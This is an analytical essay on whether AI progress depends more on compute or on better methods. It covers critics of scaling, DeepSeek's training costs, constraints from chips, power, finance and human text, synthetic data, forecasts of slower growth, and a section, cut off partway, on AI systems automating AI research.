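People seem to learn far more efficiently than current models. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on little text, estimate that a child has encountered fewer than 100 million words by age 13. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, roughly 200,000 times as many. Sutskever considers poor generalisation the most fundamental weakness of today's models.

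Amodei's partial answer was that training has to supply what people get from evolution as well as what they learn in a lifetime. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but relies on a visual system that evolved over millions of years. He doesn't think evolution can explain how people learn mathematics and programming, because both are too recent. He infers that people have a better general method of learning than models do, and says he has ideas about it that he can't discuss publicly.

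LeCun's own figures complicate the comparison. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he counts about three bytes per token, so 20 to 30 trillion tokens come to somewhat under 100 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

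LeCun argues that text covers too little of the world. But his evidence also suggests that children receive as much raw data as a language model, which weakens the claim that they learn from very little data.

However, most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before, so the byte count greatly exaggerates the useful information. People born blind also learn language, mathematics and programming without any visual data. The human advantage in learning from few examples therefore looks real, at least for these subjects.

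The human example shows that better learning methods are possible, but it doesn't show that anyone will find one in the next ten years or that such a method would need few chips. Sutskever himself says that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

### Hooker on compute and performance

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and performance has become strained and hard to predict. For example, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores of small models rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker worked at Google and led research at Cohere before founding Adaption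 Labs, a start-up that aims to build models that keep learning after release.

She attributes these gains to better data and to techniques such as distillation, training models to follow instructions, and letting them look up information. She also thinks a more efficient architecture will eventually replace the Transformer. Training minimises the average error, so rare facts and patterns have little influence on the weights. Small models learn the common patterns well, and a larger model helps mostly by learning the rare ones. In her view, developers are using enormous amounts of compute to learn a small fraction of their data inefficiently.

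Her examples compare models by size, which can be a poor guide to training compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3 8B thus had 4% of Falcon's parameters but used almost a fifth as much compute. BLOOM used only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than Llama 3 8B, because its developers trained it on about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends.

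Falcon is still a good example for Hooker, because a model trained with a fifth of the compute outperformed it. But part of that model's lead came from a better balance between model size and data, so the result is weaker evidence against scale than it seems.

Hooker's later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* adds that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's pre-training loss. Independent research supports her doubts about predicting skills. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found that only 39% of cases closely fit a simple linear trend. It is therefore risky to promise that a larger model will acquire a particular skill, but this does not mean that larger models improve less.

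By February 2026, Hooker was making her case more strongly: "Scaling laws are broken now" (The Indian Express, *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, 2026). She also predicted that no frontier laboratory would quadruple the size of its model in the next year (Observer, *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom*, 2026).

That prediction could come true even if scaling doesn't slow down. Under the Chinchilla rule, a fivefold increase in compute each year calls for models only about √5, or 2.2, times as large. Quadrupling the size in a year would take 16 times the compute.

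Hooker and Sutskever disagree about how much compute reinforcement learning uses. Hooker told The Indian Express that it takes far less than pre-training and gives a much higher return, so success will depend more on innovation than on having the most chips. Sutskever, citing posts on social media, told Patel that companies now seem to spend more compute on it than on pre-training. Hooker's description fits the first reasoning models, but xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggests that the two stages already used about the same amount of compute in that model. If developers keep expanding reinforcement learning, it may become one of the largest uses of compute.

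All three critics run companies that depend on finding an alternative to the industry's usual approach. Their claims therefore deserve the same caution as those of Amodei, who has a commercial interest in scale.

### The rising price of fewer errors

Some researchers doubt that anyone can afford to keep relying on compute. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, collected results from more than 1,000 papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks. They started from statistical theory, which suggests that making a model's error k times smaller takes at least k² times as much data. In deep learning, the network usually has to grow with the data. Compute depends on the product of the two, so it rises by a factor of at least k² × k² = k⁴.

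Halving the error should therefore take at least 2⁴, or 16, times the compute. But in a 2021 article for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the same team wrote that in practice compute had grown with at least the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error took more than 500 times as much. By extrapolation, a network that misidentified only 5% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test, would cost about $100 billion to train.

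The corrected Chinchilla formula falls between these figures, although it measures reducible loss instead of the share of wrong answers:

| Relationship | Compute needed to halve the error | Time needed if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum, fourth power | 16× | 1.7 years |
| Corrected Chinchilla formula | 49× | 2.4 years |
| Past results, ninth power | 512× | 3.9 years |

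Thompson and colleagues concluded that this path was becoming unsustainable and that further progress would require much more efficient methods. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes a similar point about language models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In most fields, people would see the need for such increases as a sign that an approach was scaling badly.

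Thompson and colleagues were right about diminishing returns, but companies proved willing to pay for fivefold yearly growth in training compute, far more than the argument implied. Developers also found more efficient methods, as the researchers had said they would need to. The argument becomes stronger if companies can't keep paying for that growth. Even then, it would show only that compute was becoming a less affordable source of progress. Research on new methods may have diminishing returns too, and the calculation does not compare them with those of compute.

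### DeepSeek and the developers with fewer chips

If methods matter more than scale, a laboratory with good ideas and few chips should be able to compete with the richest ones. In January 2025, many investors thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. It released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek had estimated that training V3, the model on which it built R1, cost $5.6 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. On 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

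DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out the later training of R1. Laboratories use most of their research compute outside final training runs, so comparing this number with another company's total budget is misleading.

Amodei replied within days in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged that V3 trailed the best US models by the equivalent of roughly a factor of two in compute. By those estimates, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train as a US model from a year earlier (4 × 2 = 8). He said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million to $50 million, an eighth is about $4 million to $6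 million, which matches DeepSeek's figure.

Amodei concluded that V3 was an expected point on an existing cost curve, and that the novelty was a Chinese company getting there first. He had an interest in this conclusion, as a competitor who argued in the same essay for stricter export controls on chips. But his arithmetic is reasonable, and it partly supports the critics of scale, because a fourfold yearly fall in cost comes largely from better methods.

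Chinese developers have since remained close behind. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best US ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a gap of between 4 and 14 months. In late 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by about 3 months on average.

The gap in compute looks much larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in a dataset of large AI clusters and China had about 15%, a ratio of five to one. This ratio is rough because the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total.

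A seven-month lag may sound too short for such a large shortage of chips, but it is about what one would expect. Suppose that Chinese developers train with a fifth of the compute and use equally good software. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year (fivefold from compute and threefold from software), the time they need to catch up is

ln 5 / ln 15 = 0.59 years, or about seven months.

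With tenfold software progress, the expected lag would be five months. If the largest US runs use ten times as much compute rather than five times, the expected lag would be ten months with the slower software progress and seven with the faster. So the short lag mostly reflects how quickly the frontier moves, and is only weak evidence that Chinese developers have made up for missing chips with better methods.

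Even DeepSeek, a laboratory famous for efficiency and with little reason to exaggerate the value of compute, considers compute a constraint. In its December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The company planned to close the gap by scaling up pre-training.

Mertens and colleagues also expect developers without superior access to compute to fall behind at the frontier. However, their compute figure for DeepSeek's V3 is doubtful and probably makes the company look less efficient than it is.

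### What followers learn from leaders

Even if a laboratory with little compute fully caught up with the leaders, that would not prove it could have led, because a follower can save compute by distilling a stronger model, which means training on its outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. When DeepSeek published R1 in *Nature* later that year, it denied deliberately using OpenAI's outputs to pre-train V3. But it acknowledged that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 could have learned indirectly. Nobody outside the company can measure how much compute this saved.

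Published research lets followers use less compute on experiments. DeepSeek did not have to invent the Transformer or mixture-of-experts models, or find out whether they worked in large training runs. Even a secret method helps rivals once its results are public. Sutskever told Patel that when a company succeeds with a new approach, others may not know how it works but will know that something different is possible, "and that is information". DeepSeek has in turn published many of its own methods, which any US laboratory can use with more chips.

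The critics would have better evidence if a laboratory with little compute produced the world's most capable model. By Epoch AI's measure, no Chinese laboratory did so between 2023 and early 2026.

### The predictions and the results so far

It is not yet clear whether any of the three critics is right. LeCun's claim has no deadline, and Sutskever's earliest date for human-like learning is 2030. Hooker's prediction about model size runs until February 2027, but outsiders may be unable to check it even then, because the leading US companies rarely publish their models' sizes.

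Progress since they made these claims supports their interest in new methods more than their doubts about current ones. Epoch AI's review describes a year in which models improved without much growth in training compute, as one would expect if methods and data can sustain progress for a while. But the models that improved were mostly language models trained with reinforcement learning, the kind of system that Sutskever expects to peter out and LeCun considers a dead end.

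Results on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark show how scale and methods can combine. The benchmark is a set of visual puzzles that test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. GPT-4o, a model without long reasoning, solved about 5%. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much inference compute. A year later, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at about $12 a puzzle. It had estimated that o3's best result cost about $4,500 a puzzle, roughly 390 times as much.

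Reinforcement learning made the first jump possible, but OpenAI also used a lot of compute to get the record score. Better methods then made a similar result cheap. Even here, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much each input contributed, because the company has not published the training compute of either model. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the benchmark's public examples, which may explain part of the gain.

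Scale and methods are also hard to separate in principle. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren Millidge (2026) agrees that larger models trained with more compute get better, but warns that getting this improvement is harder than it sounds. A company that makes a huge training run stable has improved its methods, although outsiders may see only a larger run.

Industry-wide figures also suggest a mixture. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Extra compute would then explain about 63% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 1.8 could come from better software or chips better suited to running agents. The capacity to run agents measures how much work they can do, which may grow faster or slower than the difficulty of the problems they can solve.

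## Will compute or data run short, and what would a shortage do?

AI companies already have more demand than their chips can serve, but their stock of chips is still growing severalfold a year. That growth will probably slow around the end of the decade, mainly because of cost. A shortage of human-written text may start to limit the largest training runs at about the same time. How much AI progress would then slow depends on whether improving the software requires ever more compute for experiments, and the evidence so far can't settle that.

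### The 2022 forecast

In the CSET report *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that the growth of training compute could not last. They calculated when it would become impossible to sustain the trend OpenAI had reported, in which compute for the largest models doubled every 3.4 months.

They began with money. At Google's advertised cloud prices, a petaFLOPS-day of training (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) cost about $450. The trend called for a model of just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021, which would have cost more than $450 million. If prices stayed the same, the cost of a single training run would soon have passed some famous projects:

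| Comparison | Cost | Date when one training run would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Everything the US economy produces in a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

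Even if compute per dollar had doubled every two years, the last date would have moved only to May 2027.

Chips would have run out sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and that each lasted three years. If the compute used for training had stayed on trend, by December 2025 a single model would have needed all of those chips for three years. If the supply had been ten times larger than they estimated, that date would have come only a year later.

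Lohn and Musser's third limit was the difficulty of using so many chips together. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, so developers split them across many, which must constantly exchange results. Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model, ran on 4,480 chips, with each copy of the model spread over 280 of them. Lohn and Musser thought congestion between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Their three limits did not include electric power, which is now one of the most discussed.

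They expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not already, and progress to depend more on better algorithms, better hardware and specialised applications. But they did not expect algorithms to make up for all the lost growth, because algorithmic efficiency had improved far less than training compute had grown.

The trend did break. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 1/900 of the compute that the trend implied for that month. The chip calculation also holds up well. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of roughly 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips together would have needed about six years to train the model that the trend implied for December 2025.

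Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what followed. Training compute kept growing four to five times a year, and coordinating chips proved manageable. According to the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, developers trained Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 on about 100,000 H100s each, more than 20 times as many chips as Megatron-Turing used.

Companies have also been far more willing to pay than Lohn and Musser expected. They thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on a single model as the search for the Higgs boson cost. Probably nobody has, but Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic now spends about three times that much on compute and infrastructure every year. The industry's yearly investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, or about 3% of US GDP, compared with the 2.2% that Lohn and Musser used for the Apollo programme.

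The shift towards algorithms that they expected has been only partial. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year. If software improves threefold a year, compute growing at that rate would have supplied 69% of the growth in effective compute. On the same assumption, the fivefold annual growth in compute of recent years supplies 59%, which is still more than software's share.

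### Chips, power and money in late 2026

The world's supply of compute is growing more slowly than the leading companies' use of it. Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may be slowing further, but the change isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

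OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. It could grow faster than the industry's total because OpenAI started with a small share of that total. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest served recommendation systems, smaller developers, cloud customers and other laboratories.

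The largest data centres have grown faster still. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Prometheus was the largest in May 2026, with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the largest by November. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026 and Meta's planned Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. That would be a doubling every ten months, slower than the pace so far, though companies may have plans that outsiders haven't found.

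Electric power has not stopped this growth. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power capacity can grow more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity. But a company whose site takes two years to build must still decide in 2026 how much compute it will need in 2028.

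Memory and packaging have limited the supply of AI chips more than processors have. An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and a special packaging process joins them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that makers of phones, computers and networking equipment use most of the advanced processors, so AI companies can get more by outbidding them. AI companies already use nearly all the memory and packaging, so they can get more only if suppliers build new factories.

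Higher component prices are adding to companies' capital spending. They account for about $25 billion of the $190 billion Microsoft planned to spend in its 2026 financial year, and they led Meta to raise its 2026 plan by $10 billion, Epoch AI reports. Processors may no longer be easy to get either. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described a shortage at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, as well as constraints on memory and data centres.

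It is becoming harder for the largest cloud companies to fund their growth in computing from profits alone. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts their capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, and gives a figure of over $1 trillion for 2027. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in that year's third quarter. The companies would then need to fund further growth from borrowing, reserves or new investors.

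Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI computing. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind this expansion and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees part of the payments on $30 billion of this chip debt. Most of the guaranteed debt carries 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion of the chip debt carries 8.5%, partly because its lenders would be the last to recover their money after a default.

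The Information calls capital, not compute, the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The two views apply to different stages of growth. Anthropic's loans show that a fast-growing company can borrow tens of billions of dollars with help from its suppliers, but not that the whole industry could borrow several trillion, especially if revenue grew more slowly and the same few suppliers had guaranteed many of the loans.

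### Demand for inference

AI companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models, and customers' demand seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40% of all AI computing power, could have generated 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 in response to short requests. This assumes they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The estimate falls to 500 million tokens a second for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, as in long programming tasks, because the chips must process and store far more text for each answer.

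Epoch AI estimates that demand is between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold. If demand was 4 billion and capacity 20 billion, demand would catch up in about a year and a half. For long requests, demand may already have exceeded capacity. These figures are rough because nobody knows the size of the models behind today's demand, and more efficient models would let the same chips produce more tokens.

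Customers had already noticed a shortage by the spring of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's server capacity was not keeping up and that paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Chiam and colleagues believed that Anthropic would have added even more revenue that February with more compute. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of the year, and even Nvidia's Hopper chips, almost two generations old, became more expensive to rent on demand.

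### How far could training grow by 2030?

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered power, chip production, data and the "latency wall", a minimum time each training step takes because chips must wait for each other's results. Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. In its central estimates, power was the tightest limit, allowing runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while chip production allowed about 9 × 10²⁹, data 2 × 10³⁰ and latency 3 × 10³¹.

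A run of that size would take 400 times as much compute as Grok 4. If compute keeps growing four to five times a year, runs would reach that size in 2029. Completing one in nine months would take about 21 million H100s working at 40% of their rated speed, roughly the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Lower-precision arithmetic could reduce the number of chips needed, and a developer could spread the run over several sites.

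Later estimates of power use point in the same direction. *Scaling Intelligence*, by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will each draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. At the start of 2026, all the world's AI chips together needed just over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

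Epoch AI's broader later report, *AI in 2030*, similarly concludes that investment, data, hardware and energy could all support continued growth until 2030. It considers the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend to be a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research.

You's 2026 analysis is less optimistic about growth once the leading laboratories can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. If two companies together had 20% of the total and grew fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, they would have 40% in about two and a half years and more than 80% in five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. In You's view, this would be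 feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

So the binding limit in his analysis is the size of the economy, whereas in 2024 it was power. He doesn't expect progress to stop. If investment stayed level, companies would still add new and better chips every year and could keep training new models with what they had.

Growth in training compute may slow sooner because training runs stop getting longer. Since 2020, developers have made their largest runs about 1.4 times as long each year, which has raised training compute without extra chips. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months by around 2027. Beyond that, a developer would usually do better to start later, with newer chips and better methods. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

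### How much human text is left?

The best-known forecast of when language models will run out of text is *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. The 2024 version estimates that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continue, a single training run will use a dataset as large as this stock between 2026 and 2032.

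The original version predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The revised version is more optimistic because research showed that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and scientific papers, and that models can learn from the same text more than once. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for both findings. It excludes private messages, which contain a great deal of text that developers can't easily or lawfully use.

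The Chinchilla rule recommends 20 training tokens per parameter, so the stock of 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training that model would take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion, or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 54 times as much as Grok 4 used. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that level around the start of 2028. The text would last longer if they put much of their compute into reinforcement learning, which needs little new human text, and would run out sooner if they trained smaller models on more data than the rule recommends.

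Running out of text would have only a mild effect at first. Epoch AI's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would ideally use 820 trillion tokens. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer with only 300 trillion could reach the same loss with a larger model and about a third more compute. At ten times that scale, making up for the missing text would take more than a thousand times the compute. These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the models used to fit it, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but they illustrate why a shortage that developers barely notice in one generation of models might severely limit the next.

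### Repeated and synthetic data

A developer who runs short of text can train on it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured the value of doing so in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with about 400 training runs and models of up to 9 billion parameters. They replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number:

D_eff = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(k−1)/15.4))]

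Here U is the number of different tokens and k is the number of times each one appears in training. The constant 15.4 comes from the paper's experiments and determines how quickly repetition loses its value.

| Passes through the data | Equivalent amount of new data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0× |
| 4 | 3.7× |
| 16 | 10.6× |
| 64 | 16.1× |
| Unlimited | 16.4× |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training on four times as much new text. After 16 passes, most of the possible benefit is gone, and no amount of repetition is worth more than about 16 times the original data. Repetition can still help a lot in specialised fields where good text is scarce. For general web text, the 300 trillion tokens estimated by Villalobos and colleagues already include some of this benefit, so multiplying that figure by 16 would count some of it twice.

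Synthetic text is harder to assess. The most famous evidence against it is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a language model on human text, used its output to train the next model, and repeated this for several generations. Rare words and ideas disappeared first, and eventually the models produced nonsense. Each model saw only a sample of the text its predecessor could produce, and the errors built up.

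In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original human text and added each generation's synthetic text to it, whereas the collapse experiments had mostly replaced the old data with the new. With this change, the models no longer got steadily worse. This is closer to what developers do, since laboratories have no reason to throw away their human data. Model collapse is therefore a good reason to keep human text and filter synthetic text, but weak evidence that synthetic text is useless.

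Some synthetic text is clearly useful. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite ordinary web pages in other styles, such as an encyclopedia article or a series of questions and answers. Training on a mixture of original and rewritten pages was about three times as fast as training on the originals alone. The rewriting added few new facts, so the benefit came mostly from presenting existing ones in a form that was easier to learn. Rewriting therefore helps models learn more from a given stock of human text, but they still need that text.

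Only a source of new information could fully replace human text. Programs that check answers provide this for mathematics and code, but for most other subjects developers still pay people. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported, citing The Information, that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments over the following year. That would be roughly a quarter of what the company spent on research and training compute in 2025. This kind of data is expensive because experts must design the tasks and decide how to score them, and experts' time, unlike chips, does not get cheaper.

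A shortage of human text would therefore lead developers to spend more on compute to rewrite text, generate solutions and check them, and more on the experts whose work compute can't yet replace.

### How much would slower compute growth delay progress?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a compute slowdown would affect models' "time horizon", a practical measure of ability used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled every seven months.

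Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. The second describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is experiment compute. More experiments produce faster improvement, to a degree set by λ. The parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

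Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows exactly as fast as E^λ, so in the long run algorithms grow λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If training and experiment compute also grow at the same rate, the result is

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, and multiplying 0.454 by 1.95 gives 0.89. The horizon should therefore grow nearly as fast as compute, as it did at OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months. If growth in compute halves, which on a logarithmic scale means twofold a year, the horizon doubles only every 14 months.

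To test part of the model, they compared models of different sizes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The algorithms were the same within each family, so the model implied that the logarithm of time horizon would rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after they corrected for models trained on too little or too much data. But the test covered only two families, they estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

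The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth has slowed.

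If the flattening for large models is real, the delays are longer. In a version of the forecast that includes the flattening, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two. All these dates assume the trend measured up to 2025, so faster progress since then would make them earlier.

Most of the delay comes from the assumption that experiment compute alone drives better algorithms. A slowdown in compute then does its damage twice, first through smaller training runs and then through fewer experiments. Suppose instead that software would keep improving 3.5-fold a year, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues derive from their data, whatever happened to compute. The same value of γ then gives very different results:

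| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon if software depends on compute | Doubling time if software improves 3.5-fold regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2× | 14 months | 9 months |
| None | Steady doubling ends | 15 months |

Both versions fit the past equally well because compute grew steadily throughout, so nobody could observe how software would have progressed without that growth. The recent year of progress without much larger training runs doesn't show which version is right either, because OpenAI's total computing power kept growing rapidly and its researchers could still run more experiments.

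Whitfill and colleagues tried a less extreme version of their model, in which algorithms depend on both compute and researchers, giving researchers about two-thirds of the weight. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, close to the 50% in the main model. Including researchers changes the result so little because their number grows much more slowly than compute. The result would change if research labour suddenly grew much faster, and they state that their model rules out AI systems speeding up software research without more compute.

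The history of the Transformer is some evidence that progress depends on compute, because the Transformer's advantage grew with larger training runs. Improvements in data are evidence against this, since people can write and select better examples without many more chips. The truth probably lies between the two columns of the table, so a delay of several years is plausible but far from certain.

### When compute contributes less but is worth more

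People who say that compute will matter less may mean that it will contribute less growth, as Lohn and Musser forecast. For example, if yearly growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 1.5-fold while software kept improving threefold, compute's share of the growth in effective compute would fall from 59% to 27%.

Even that conclusion holds only if software progress doesn't depend on compute. In the model used by Whitfill and colleagues, when compute growth slows, software progress slows in proportion, so larger training runs still supply about half of overall progress however much it slows.

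A smaller contribution from compute also doesn't mean that an extra chip is worth less. If companies slow their chip purchases, rents help to show why. If larger runs and more experiments no longer helped, unused chips would pile up and rents would fall. A shortage of chips would instead push rents up and leave every laboratory wanting more than it could get. Rents rose in 2026, even for old chips.

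Those rents mostly reflect customers' demand for answers, so they aren't proof that more training compute has become more useful. But they make research more expensive. A chip running an experiment can't serve a paying customer at the same time, and a laboratory short of chips gives up more revenue for each experiment. If software progress depends on experiments, a shortage caused by the commercial success of today's models could slow the development of later ones.

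Lohn and Musser's advice to prioritize researchers over compute makes sense if extra compute has lost much of its value, or if nobody can buy enough of it to matter. But if chips are scarce and still valuable, a country or company that secures more of them gains a larger advantage than it would have when they were plentiful, even while compute contributes less to the growth of the field as a whole.

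## If AI systems do the research, does compute matter more or less?

If AI systems take over AI research, compute will matter more if the work still depends on running large numbers of experiments, and less if extra thinking can replace those experiments. Most of the evidence suggests that experiments will stay important, but that evidence is thin. The one direct attempt to measure the trade-off gave opposite answers under different ways of counting compute.

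Skilled researchers are scarce and take years to recruit and train. Once an AI system could do their work, a company could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Whitfill and colleagues left this possibility out when they forecast that a slowdown in compute would delay progress by several years. In its most extreme form, a "software-only intelligence explosion", AI systems improve their own software, which makes them smarter or more numerous, so they improve it even faster, without any extra chips.

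### When would the loop speed up?

The answer depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Researchers describe this with a number, r, the returns to software research. Under Epoch AI's definition, doubling the total research ever done multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Efficiency therefore doubles if r is 1, quadruples if r is 2, and rises by 41% if r is 0.5.

In the simplest model, the stock of chips is fixed and AI systems do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient then lets the same chips do twice as much research a month:

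A = S^r and dS/dt ∝ A

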